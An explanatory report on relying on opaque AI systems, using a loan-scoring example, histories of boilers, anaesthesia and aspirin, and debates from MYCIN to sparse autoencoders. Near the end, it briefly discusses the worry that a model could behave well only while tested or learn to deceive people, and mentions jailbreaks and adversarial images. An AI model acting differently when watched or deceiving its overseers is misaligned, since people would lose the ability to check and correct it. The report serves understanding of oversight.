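# Relying on AI systems without understanding them

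## What does it mean to understand an AI system, or to rely on one without understanding it?

People rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system without understanding it when they act on its output but cannot follow how the system produced it. A radiologist may act on a program's reading of a scan, a bank on a program's estimate that a borrower will repay, or a student on a chatbot's answer. Often nobody, including the engineers who built the system, could fully explain the output. Philosophers and computer scientists call such a system opaque, or a black box, meaning that people know only its inputs and outputs. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why an AI application gives a certain output for a given input, or why some models do so well on new data.

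People have always depended on things they could not explain. Few drivers could describe what happens inside a gearbox, but somebody at the factory could, and could also work out why a car jumps out of third gear. Nobody can do the same for much of today's AI, because of how engineers make it.

### Written programs and trained networks

An ordinary program consists of instructions that a person wrote. If a payroll program deducts too much tax, a programmer can look for the line that does it, read it and correct it. The search may take a week, and in an old program nobody may remember why the line is there, but the line exists and someone wrote it for a reason.

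A neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI, has no such lines for the decisions it produces. It consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a "weight" (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. The makers choose the architecture (the number of units and how they connect), the data, and an objective, which is a numerical measure of how good an output is.

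A training procedure, rather than the developers, sets the weights. It starts with weights that are more or less random, runs examples through the network, measures how far the output falls short of the objective, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the shortfall. It repeats this an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and billions or trillions of examples. In an image model, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones faces, without anyone programming them to do so.

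A second stage refines the result, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. According to the same survey, developers at this stage typically alternate between applying a technique and running tests until the tests show that the model meets their specifications. So developers, too, rely largely on results to guide them. "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge," researchers at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). Its competitor Anthropic had written in a 2023 post, excerpted on Slashdot as *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, that engineers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each unit does simple arithmetic, but do not know why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see.

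### One loan, decided twice

That can sound like a contradiction, and a small invented case helps. Suppose a bank scores each applicant with a three-term formula, counting money in thousands:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt + 3 × years in current job

The bank lends to anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant earns 40,000 a year, owes 15,000 and has held the same job for three years. The score is 20 − 12 + 9 = 17, so the bank refuses the loan.

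Anyone can use the formula to explain this refusal. The applicant fell three points short, and one more year in the job, 6,000 more in income or 3,750 less in debt would have closed the gap. The formula weighs these factors the same way for every applicant, and it does not directly use age or address. But a formula can be easy to read and still be a bad rule. This one doesn't show whether 0.8 is the right number, or whether people who stay in their jobs really do repay more often. The bank needs repayment records to check either.

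Now the bank replaces the formula with a network. It takes in 200 facts from the application and the account history, passes them through two middle layers of 100 units each, and outputs one number, the estimated chance that the applicant will repay. The network has 30,100 weights (200 × 100, plus 100 × 100, plus 100), all learned from the bank's past loans. The bank lends only at 0.90 or above, and the same applicant gets 0.86, so the bank refuses the loan.

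The bank can still list every multiplication behind the 0.86, and anyone with the file can repeat them. An analyst can run the case again with 3,750 less debt and find, say, that the output rises to 0.91. The bank can also look up how often past borrowers with similar outputs repaid, which it may care about most.

But the rerun holds for this applicant only. How much a debt matters depends on the other 199 numbers, so the same reduction might do nothing for the next applicant, or even lower the output. An analyst could chart the result for every plausible combination of three inputs, but nobody could do so for 200. The numbers in the middle layers also don't come with names such as "steady" or "overstretched". As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out for scientific models, the features that a network constructs may stand for quantities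 with no clear meaning to experts in the field. If some mixture of address and shopping habits stands in for nationality, no weight is labelled "nationality", and the bank would have to look for the effect from outside the network.

The philosopher Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses the example of a refused credit card to explain why opacity troubles people. Someone who asks why they were refused wants a justification they could accept or dispute, as well as the causes of the output, and they may suspect that the real criterion was unfair. A formula gives them something to dispute, but a list of thirty thousand multiplications doesn't, even though it is a complete causal account.

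### What there is to understand, and who understands it

The loan case already contains several kinds of understanding, and a person can have one without the others:

- *How people made the system*: the architecture, the data, the objective, the tests it passed.
- *How it computes*: what its internal parts do, and how they combine to produce outputs in general.
- *Why it gave this output*: an explanation of the particular case, such as the refusal above.
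- *Where it fails*: the kinds of case in which its outputs tend to be wrong.

The bank's modelling team may know in detail how its network was made and have a fair idea of how it fails, but know almost nothing about what the middle layers represent. A clerk who has worked with the system every day for a year may know its failures better than the team does, though nobody is likely to know all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current capabilities "jagged" because the same system may do very well on hard tests and fail at some basic tasks. It also warns that test results from before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

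The philosopher Kathleen Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises: knowledge of how an algorithm functions as a whole, of how code implements it, and of how a particular run went, including the hardware and the input data. Engineers can read the code that runs a neural network and record every number in a run, but they lack knowledge of how the network functions as a whole.

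It also matters who lacks the understanding. Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea of opacity to philosophers in discussing computer simulations, defined a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on knowledge of the result. Zednik argued in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that a system is therefore opaque only relative to particular people, and that different people need different things to make it less opaque. Many of them would not get what they need from looking at the learned weights.

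Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* lists people who design, operate and regulate AI systems and people affected by their outputs. In the loan example, the loan officer who uses the system needs to know when to overrule the number it shows. The bank that deploys it needs to know whether last year's error rate will hold next year. The system's developer wants to know which change in training would remove a fault. The refused applicant wants to know what to change or contest, and a regulator wants to know whether thousands of such decisions together disadvantage some group.

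These people also lack understanding for different reasons. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three in 2016, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out for medical AI. A company may conceal how its system works. The person affected may lack the technical training to follow it. Or the mathematics may handle far more quantities at once than people can reason about. Burrell separated these reasons to match each with a remedy, an approach that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends to the oversight of AI. Disclosure can end secrecy, and teaching can make up for missing skills. Neither removes the mismatch in scale, so the applicant would understand no more if the bank published all 30,100 weights.

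Müller draws a similar line between "shallow" opacity, where the bank could find out its reasons but does not disclose them, and the "standard" black box, where its experts do not know them either. He adds "deep" opacity for what experts could not possibly find out. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) comes close to this last category, arguing that virtually all systems produced by machine learning on large datasets are opaque in principle, to developers as much as to users, in core aspects of their training and functioning. That may be too strong, and it is safer to call these systems opaque with present methods. OpenAI's researchers have traced a few simple behaviours step by step inside small, specially built models, though they add that they are far from doing the same for the most powerful ones.

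Asking a chatbot for its reasons doesn't settle the matter either. A June 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, *on humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of llms*, observes that the running model also lacks clear access to its own internal workings. Its explanation of itself is another output, which may be informative but still needs checking.

### Blackboxing

Everything so far concerns people who want to look inside a machine but cannot. The inside of a machine can also go unseen because nobody has any reason to look.

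The French sociologist Bruno Latour used the term "blackboxing" for the way scientific and technical work becomes invisible through its own success. When a machine runs efficiently, he wrote in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), people need to attend only to what goes in and what comes out. Paradoxically, then, "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become." Latour took the image of the black box from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control systems. As he explained in the introduction to *Science in Action* (1987), cyberneticians drew a box in place of any machinery too complex to set out, and needed to know only its input and output.

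Latour's example of blackboxing is an overhead projector in a lecture. While it works, people in the room barely notice it. When it breaks down and repairers adjust the lens and tighten the bulb, the audience sees that it is made of parts, each with its own function and each a black box itself. Once it works again, people stop noticing it, so Latour called blackboxing reversible. Blackboxing hides people as well as components. This is also true of AI, where a smooth answer on a screen gives no hint of the workers who collected, cleaned and labelled the training data.

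Relying on something without understanding it need not be foolish. The sociologists Bijker and Law remark that anyone who stopped to ask why saucepans and refrigerators take the form they do would never get the morning coffee made. They write that daily life demands "a tactical lack of curiosity", which has costs as well as benefits.

Latour described a pattern he saw in science and engineering but did not measure it, and it applies to AI only with a change. His repairers open the projector and find a lens and a bulb, whose functions they know, whereas the bank's engineers find 30,100 numbers when they open the faulty loan network. The engineers can retrain the network or put a filter around it, and confirm by testing that the fault is gone, without ever learning what it was. A trained network can therefore be obscure both because it works well enough that few people look inside and because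 those who do look cannot make out much. Better understanding of how models reach their outputs, known as interpretability, would help with the second problem but might not change the first.

### Opacity, reliance and complacency

In this report, opacity means that the people concerned can see a system's outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them. Reliance means acting on a system's output, whether or not one has checked or understood it. Complacency means checking a system less than the stakes and the evidence about its errors warrant.

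Complacency in this sense is a failure to check properly, and a person can avoid it while understanding very little. Suppose the bank lets its network decide on small overdrafts, and nobody reads the individual cases. Every month, though, an auditor draws a sample, compares the estimates with what borrowers repaid, and has the power to switch the system off. The bank is relying on something it does not understand, but it is not complacent. It becomes complacent if it then gives the network mortgages as well, drops the monthly sample because the results were always good, and carries on through a sharp rise in interest rates. It would be just as complacent if it did the same with the three-term formula, which everyone at the bank can read.

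Biologists' use of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, looks more like the overdraft example. Beisbart reports that the model has predicted more than 200 million structures, and that comparisons with data have shown that a high fraction of its predictions are highly accurate. A biologist can cite those comparisons as a reason to trust a new prediction, even without understanding how the model works.

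Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong. It differs from carelessness, because a careful auditor will sometimes miss an error and a careless one may go years without encountering one. Complacency doesn't have to come from laziness either. Psychologists have found it in people doing several tasks at once, when the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010).

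Understanding a system still helps in deciding how much to check it. That depends on how likely the system is to fail in the case at hand, and past results are a guide only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones. Someone who knows why the network gives the outputs it does can sometimes predict that a rise in interest rates will make it less reliable, while someone who knows only its record has to wait and see whether borrowers default, or check more in the meantime.

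This leaves three separate questions: whether people stop wanting to understand AI systems once the systems work, whether they stop checking them, and whether they should mind. A person may tell a pollster that explanations matter but never open one, while an auditor with no interest in how the model works internally may still check every tenth loan. Surveys and experiments can't settle whether either of them should behave differently, because that depends on how much harm an unexplained error would do and what would be lost by doing without the system.

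## Which earlier technologies worked before anyone understood them, and what kept them safe?

Steam engines, anaesthetics and aspirin were widely used long before anyone could explain how they worked. People trusted them because they had seen them work, much as a bank comes to trust a lending model it cannot interpret. To keep them safe, people relied on tests, dose limits, inspections and reports of harm, which they often adopted only after a disaster.

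### Steam engines and boilers

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, installed an engine to pump water from a coal mine near Dudley. He knew that steam shrinks sharply when it cools into water, and that air pressure then pushes a piston into the space it leaves. He did not know what heat is, or how much work a tonne of coal could do at most. Neither did James Watt, who in 1769 patented an engine that used much less coal. As late as 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that people were still improving engines almost by chance.

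Carnot found that every heat engine has a limit. In its modern form, the largest share of its heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the condenser ÷ temperature of the steam)

with both temperatures in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), the limit is 19 per cent. With steam at 200 °C it is 36 per cent. Engineers now had a reason to expect that hotter steam would pay. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson built thermodynamics on Carnot's work around 1850, and Rudolf Diesel started from it when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

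Hotter steam usually means higher pressure, and nobody can predict from thermodynamics alone when a boiler will burst. That depends on how thick the metal is, what flaws it has and how far it has rusted. In 1803 one of the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four men. Trevithick afterwards fitted a second safety valve, out of the attendant's reach, and a lead plug that would melt if the water ran low. By one official count, explosions on American steamboats killed more than 2,500 people between 1816 and 1848.

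In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, burst boilers on purpose to find out why they exploded. Some engineers believed that water touching red-hot iron broke down into hydrogen, which then blew up. The experiments counted against this theory and pointed to more ordinary causes, such as weak plates and too much pressure. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which required a yearly pressure test. In this test, an inspector fills the cold boiler with water and raises the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a bad boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding.

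People can run that test without a theory of heat, but a pass shows only that the boiler was sound that day. In April 1865, three boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, a few days after a mechanic had patched one of them. Rules came later for factories than for steamboats. Massachusetts wrote its boiler code in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people.

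### Anaesthesia

Surgeons began using ether after William Morton demonstrated it in Boston in 1846, and chloroform a year later. They knew that a patient who breathed the vapour lost consciousness and usually woke up, but they didn't know why. *The volatile anesthetic isoflurane causes global suppression of neuronal activity* (Chang, Mazuera and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how inhaled anaesthetics act on molecules and cells.

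In January 1848 Hannah Greener, aged 15, died under chloroform near Newcastle during an operation on a toenail. Three years later the London physician John Snow, in *On the Administration of Chloroform*, listed her first among thirteen deaths, most of them during minor operations on fingers, toes and teeth. He blamed overdose. Ten of the thirteen patients had breathed the chloroform from a handkerchief or napkin, which gave no control over the strength of the vapour. The list can't prove that handkerchiefs were more dangerous than other methods, because it doesn't show how many patients survived each one. But Snow had also found in animal experiments that with diluted vapour the pulse continued for many seconds after breathing stopped. He therefore told doctors to dilute the vapour with air in a suitable apparatus, and to have someone who understood the signs do nothing but watch the patient's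 breathing and eyes.

Doctors could follow Snow's advice without knowing how chloroform killed, which they debated for decades. In 1889 *The Hyderabad Commission on the Action of Chloroform* concluded from experiments on 141 dogs that chloroform could not kill as long as the patient kept breathing. *Report of the Third Hyderabad Chloroform Commission* (1893) recounts conflicting results from other competent experimenters. In 1911 the physician Goodman Levy showed that even light chloroform anaesthesia can cause a fatal heart rhythm. So Snow's explanation was incomplete, and some patients would have died however carefully their doctors followed his rules.

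Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that the better an anaesthetic dissolves in fat, the more potent it is, and concluded that it works by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, according to *Touch, light, wounding*, a review of how anaesthetics affect plants, Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same pattern in a firefly protein that contains no fat. Chemists still used the correlation to estimate roughly how strong a new compound would be, but could no longer take it as proof of the theory. Chang and colleagues recently watched the nerve cells of a tiny worm as they raised the dose of isoflurane, a common anaesthetic. They found that the drug damped each cell roughly in proportion to how active the cell had been, with no special target among them.

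Anaesthesia nevertheless became much safer. Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, cite estimates of about 5,000 deaths a year from general anaesthesia in the United States in the 1970s and roughly half as many in the 1980s. In 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted standards for monitoring patients. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, recalls that expensive lawsuits and a 1982 television programme about anaesthesia accidents pushed the profession to act. The first standard required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout, because some practitioners had been leaving unconscious patients on a ventilator during breaks. The second required continual checks on oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature.

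Eichhorn, who helped to write the standards, gives them much of the credit for making anaesthesia safer, and points out that insurers cut anaesthetists' premiums steeply. The direct evidence is weaker. Nine Harvard hospitals had 11 major anaesthetic accidents in more than a million cases between 1976 and 1988. Only one happened after the hospitals adopted similar standards in 1985, but Islam and Auerbach note that the difference was not statistically significant. They also describe a randomised trial of pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen in the blood, in 20,802 patients. The device detected more episodes of low oxygen, but the trial did not show that it reduced deaths or complications. Drugs and training were also improving in the same years. It is fair to conclude that anaesthetists made their work safer without a theory of how the drugs act, but the evidence does not show that any one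 device was responsible.

### Aspirin and thalidomide

The chemist Felix Hoffmann made a pure, stable form of aspirin at the German firm Bayer in August 1897, and Bayer registered the name in 1899. Doctors already knew a good deal about related compounds. *The first 3500 years of aspirin history from its roots* (Montinari, Minelli and De Caterina, 2019) describes how an English clergyman, Edward Stone, gave willow bark to 50 feverish patients and reported the results in 1763, and how the Italian chemist Cesare Bertagnini took salicylic acid until his ears rang. Nobody knew why these drugs worked. In 1966 the *New York Times* called aspirin "the wonder drug that nobody understands."

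Five years later the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in inflammation. Other researchers then found that it does so by permanently disabling an enzyme. Most cells can make more of the enzyme, but platelets, the blood cells that start clots, can't because they have no nucleus. A small daily dose therefore keeps platelets from clumping while largely sparing the lining of the blood vessels. This explained how aspirin could help prevent heart attacks at doses far below those that treat inflammation.

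Lawrence Craven, a Californian doctor, reported in 1953 that none of some 8,000 patients to whom he gave aspirin had suffered a heart attack, but he had no comparison group and few colleagues took notice. Evidence about platelets later prompted proper trials. The first, in 1974, gave aspirin or a dummy pill to 1,239 men who had recently had a heart attack, and was inconclusive. In 1980 Richard Peto pooled six trials, with more than 10,000 patients, and found that aspirin reduced repeat heart attacks by 21 per cent. A mechanism can make a treatment plausible, but doctors still had to compare patients' outcomes to learn whether aspirin worked.

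Aspirin harmed patients both before and after Vane's discovery. In *Salicylates and pandemic influenza mortality, 1918-1919 pharmacology, pathology, and historic evidence*, Starko (2009) proposes that aspirin added to the deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, because doctors prescribed 8 to 31 grams a day without knowing that such amounts can fill the lungs with fluid. Today's usual maximum is about 4 grams a day. In *Questioning the Salicylates and Influenza Pandemic Mortality Hypothesis in 1918–1919*, Noymer, Carreon and Johnson (2010) dispute this, and aspirin's share in those deaths remains uncertain.

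The evidence on Reye's syndrome, a disease of the brain and liver that mostly affects children after influenza or chickenpox, is much better. In *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997*, Belay, Bresee and colleagues (1999) analysed 1,207 cases that doctors and hospitals had reported. Nearly a third of the children with a known outcome died, and 82 per cent of those with a recorded blood test had traces of aspirin or a related drug. American health officials began to warn parents about aspirin in 1980, when doctors reported 555 cases, and the government required warning labels from 1986. From 1987 on, doctors reported no more than 36 cases a year. Belay and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary reports miss some cases, but not enough are missed to explain the fall.

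Vane had explained how aspirin relieves inflammation nine years before those warnings, but his explanation had not revealed the danger. Researchers found it by comparing sick children with others, and they could act on the comparison without knowing the mechanism. The CDC (1999), the American public health agency, still described the exact cause of the syndrome as unknown.

Chemists later used what they had learned from aspirin research to design rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx). It blocked the form of the enzyme involved in inflammation but spared the form that protects the stomach. Although its designers understood its target, they missed its effects on the rest of the body, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. According to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, one hypothesis is that such drugs suppress a substance that keeps blood vessels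 open but not one that promotes clots.

Much of the modern system of drug testing dates from the thalidomide disaster. The German firm Grünenthal began selling this sedative in October 1957 and promoted it as unusually safe, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It damaged about 10,000 children in the womb, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs, before the firm withdrew it in Germany in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had held up approval because she wanted better evidence of safety. Congress required makers in 1962 to show in controlled studies that a new drug works. Britain set up a national scheme for reporting side effects in 1964.

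In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, so that any difference in results comes either from the drug or from chance. This is a powerful way to test a drug without a theory of how it works, but it covers only the patients and outcomes the researchers choose to study. A trial of thalidomide as a sleeping pill in men and older women would have found that it worked well and missed the birth defects it caused when taken during pregnancy. Biochemists did not identify the main protein to which thalidomide binds until 2010. By then doctors were using the drug again, under strict controls, to treat complications of leprosy and a bone marrow cancer.

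### Intellectual debt

Drug firms test substances largely by trial and error, keep those that help, and leave the explanation for later. According to its leaflet, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, works by an unknown mechanism. In *Intellectual Debt*, the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) says that people who use such an answer before they can explain it take on "intellectual debt". Scientists sometimes find the explanation quickly, sometimes after a century, and sometimes never. Zittrain thinks the debt is often worth having, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He argues that AI is spreading this way of working far beyond medicine, a case he first made in a 2019 essay with the same title.

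His first worry is that people who don't know why an answer is right can't tell when it will stop being right. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a model turtle so that the system classified it as a rifle. Years of accurate results would not have revealed this weakness, because such images almost never occur by accident.

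Unexplained systems can also affect one another. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were offering the same used biology textbook for about $1.7 million and $2.1 million. One seller kept its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other repriced its copy each day at 1.27059 times the first's. Each rule is simple and makes some commercial sense, but together they multiply the price by about 1.268 each round, which takes a $50 book past $1.7 million in 44 rounds. Inspecting either seller's rule alone would not have revealed a mistake.

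Checking for interactions between drugs soon becomes impractical as the number of drugs grows. Ten drugs form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Zittrain writes that the number of tests must grow exponentially, which is true if any combination of drugs might matter. There are more pairs alone than anyone will test, so doctors find many interactions only after the drugs are on sale.

Nobody keeps a list of where society relies on answers it can't explain. A company that is happy with a model's answers has little reason to publish the data behind them, and the academics who might explain them may not know the model exists. Other engineers build the model into larger systems and forget about it, as builders once did with asbestos. Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" that would list these uses and include copies of important models and datasets for outside researchers to examine.

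He expects machine learning to build up debt faster than drug discovery did, for several reasons. In a passage that The Living Library reproduces, he notes that the older debts arose in a few fields suited to trial and error, whereas machine learning works wherever there is enough data. It produces predictions, seldom with a theory that anyone could test. Models also produce data that other models rely on. As models replace human judges, fewer people remain who could notice when the answers go wrong.

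The argument about speed is persuasive, but the word "debt" suggests that somebody must eventually find an explanation. Anaesthetists have worked without a full explanation since 1846. They have managed this by having a trained person at every operation, and the danger comes when that supervision stops. Even a full explanation would not remove every risk. Rofecoxib was designed around a known mechanism and still raised the risk of heart attacks.

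### How far an AI model resembles a drug

Aspirin is the same molecule today as it was in the trials of the 1970s, so those trials are still evidence about how it works in patients. A developer may revise an AI model every few months, and the new version can fail at tasks the old one did well. Users may see no sign of the change. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions and doses, though doctors may depart from these, whereas a general chatbot has no list of approved uses. The same model may draft a contract and advise a worried parent, and a good result at one task is weak evidence about the other.

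Companies also build one model into many products, sometimes without telling customers which model it is. Drug companies similarly sold thalidomide under dozens of brand names, which slowed the discovery that they were all the same drug. A single faulty software update can reach millions of people within hours. People also deliberately craft inputs to make AI models fail, a problem that aspirin doesn't have.

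Some differences favour AI. Developers can run a model on a million recorded cases without hurting anyone, and repeat the test for every new version. They can withdraw a bad update almost as fast as they released it, but nobody can take back a dose a patient has swallowed.

Defenders of opaque AI in medicine cite aspirin and anaesthesia as precedents. The comparison fits best when a model is most like a drug, as with a fixed version of a scan-reading model that hospitals have tested against ordinary care for one disease. Boilers are a better precedent for a general model that keeps changing. Owners used boilers for many purposes, altered them and wore them out, so a single approval at the factory was not enough. Inspectors had to come back, and a patched boiler needed a new test. A model also needs a new test after an update, or after a bank moves it from overdrafts to mortgages. Statistical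 methods can determine how many cases that test needs.

Snow's advice also applies to AI, if the person watching has time to act. An anaesthetist can turn off the gas when a patient's breathing falters, but a clerk who sees a thousand recommendations a day and has no practical way to refuse one is supervising only in a formal sense. Restrictions on what a model may do without approval, such as a cap on the size of the loans it may grant, are similar to dose limits.

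Reporting will be the hardest safeguard to copy for AI. The American authorities could track Reye's syndrome because they had a written case definition and a standard form, and people notice a child in a coma. An error in a letter drafted by a chatbot looks like any other mistake, and the person it harms may never learn that a model wrote it. Unless someone defines what counts as a case and records how often people use the system, a fall in complaints could mean either that the model has improved or that people have stopped looking for errors.

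## Did AI researchers ever insist on understanding their systems, and do they now?

In the 1970s, many researchers who built medical AI programs thought that a program had to be able to explain its advice. Much of the field dropped that requirement over the following decades, as methods that nobody could explain began to make better predictions. Since the mid-2010s, a smaller group has tried to work out what happens inside trained networks, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. Meanwhile, other researchers had reported that networks are easier to interpret than most of the field believed.

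### Expert systems

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, the best-known of the early medical programs, in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program whose makers write down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, and it had about 500 rules. When MYCIN asked for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After it reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules it had used.

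Shortliffe thought that doctors would not follow a computer program's advice if they could not check it, because they are responsible for their patients. In a survey that Randy Teach and Shortliffe published in 1981, doctors rated the ability to explain its advice as the most important feature of such a program, well above never making a mistake.

MYCIN also gave good advice. In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged treatment plans for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had written them. They rated MYCIN's plans acceptable 65 per cent of the time, and the plans of five Stanford specialists between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent of the time. But hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care, partly because a doctor had to sit at a terminal and answer dozens of questions about each patient.

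MYCIN's explanations were also less complete than they seemed. William Clancey, who tried to use its rules to teach medical students, pointed out in 1983 that one rule barred the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but nobody had written that down, so MYCIN could cite the rule but not the reason for it. A student who knew only the rule would not know when a doctor might sensibly break it, such as when the infection would do more harm than stained teeth.

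MYCIN could display its reasoning because people had already written that reasoning as rules. Engineers had to get each rule by interviewing a specialist, and specialists often can't say how they reach a judgement. Programs that learned from data made these interviews unnecessary, but they didn't produce reasons a doctor could read.

### Breiman's defence of opaque models

The statistician Leo Breiman thought this was a good exchange. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he complained that nearly all statisticians assumed a fairly simple formula, plus random noise, had produced their data. They fitted the formula and drew conclusions about the world from its coefficients, often without checking how well it predicted new cases. A formula that described the world poorly therefore led to poor conclusions.

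He also showed that a readable formula can mislead people into thinking they have found the only explanation. Suppose an analyst has 30 measurements and wants the five that best predict some result. There are 142,506 ways to choose five from 30, and many of the resulting formulas will fit the data almost equally well, though each gives a different account of what matters. One bank might conclude that years in a job predict repayment, while another, with the same records and an equally accurate formula, might conclude that savings do.

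Breiman's own method, the random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. He graded it A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. It cut the error rate from 17.4 per cent to 12.3 in predicting which of 155 hepatitis patients would die. He then scrambled the measurements one at a time to find out which ones its predictions depended on. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote. He thought an accurate model he couldn't interpret would teach him more about the disease than a less accurate one he could. His colleague Bradley Efron replied that the paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle."

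### The alchemy dispute

By 2017 deep neural networks had overtaken most other methods at recognising images and speech. In December of that year the Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted a prize at the field's largest conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech he complained that machine learning had become alchemy.

Rahimi granted that alchemy had produced dyes, glass and medicines, but alchemists also thought they could turn lead into gold. He did not mind if a photo-sharing service rested on that sort of knowledge, but he objected when health care and public debate came to depend on it. He complained that his colleagues adopted tricks because the tricks raised a score, then repeated explanations that nobody had tested.

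One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers and makes training much faster. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer from shifting during training. Rahimi said this was not established, and he was right to doubt it. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added noise to make those inputs shift more, and batch normalisation still helped.

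Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineers had built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude behind the charge was dangerous. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than a decade, despite good results, because they had no theory to guarantee that the networks would learn.

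LeCun is broadly right that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. Newcomen's steam engine preceded Carnot's theory by about a century, but boiler explosions killed thousands of people while engineers were still learning what caused them. Rahimi wanted more small experiments that isolate one effect and fewer prizes for beating a benchmark. He had not asked anyone to stop building networks, so LeCun's examples don't count against his proposal.

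In December 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told *Wired* that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations from AI systems. He said that people can't explain most of what they do either, and that an employer who has to justify a gut feeling about a job applicant will make up a story. He proposed that regulators instead run experiments to see whether a system is biased or would kill fewer people than a human driver. By 2023 Hinton had left Google and was warning that AI might escape human control. The kind of experiments he proposed could miss that danger if a system behaves well only while people are testing it.

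### Amodei's case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised that worry in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He argued that watching a model's behaviour is an unreliable way to find out whether it has learned to deceive people, rather like asking a man whether he is a terrorist, so researchers would have to look inside the model. He also argued that "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into doing what its makers have forbidden) are hard to block because developers can't see how a model works inside, and so discover each one only when somebody tries it.

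Amodei overstated the case when he called our ignorance of how AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology," since doctors gave ether for generations without knowing how it acted. But few engineers have designed a machine and then been unable to work out what its parts were doing.

Researchers had already found parts of image networks that they could understand. In one network, a unit that detected cars took input from units that detected wheels, and responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. Language models were harder to understand because only a few of their units (also called neurons) responded to a single word or idea, while most responded to a mix of unrelated ones. Anthropic's researchers attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them.

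Suppose, for example, that a layer has two neurons and the network must keep track of three topics. It could represent tax as (1, 0), football as (−0.5, 0.87) and weather as (−0.5, −0.87), like three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron is hard to interpret on its own because it gives −0.5 for both football and weather. The two values together still identify the topic, provided the text is about only one.

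To recover the topics, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the numbers that a layer outputs (the activations, written *x*), converts them into a long list of "features" with strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Call the rebuilt version *x̂*. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

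‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first part is the error in rebuilding. The second is a penalty that pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two. In the toy case, a good autoencoder would describe (−0.5, 0.87) as one feature at strength 1. Researchers, or another AI model, then read the texts in which that feature is strong and name it, for example "football".

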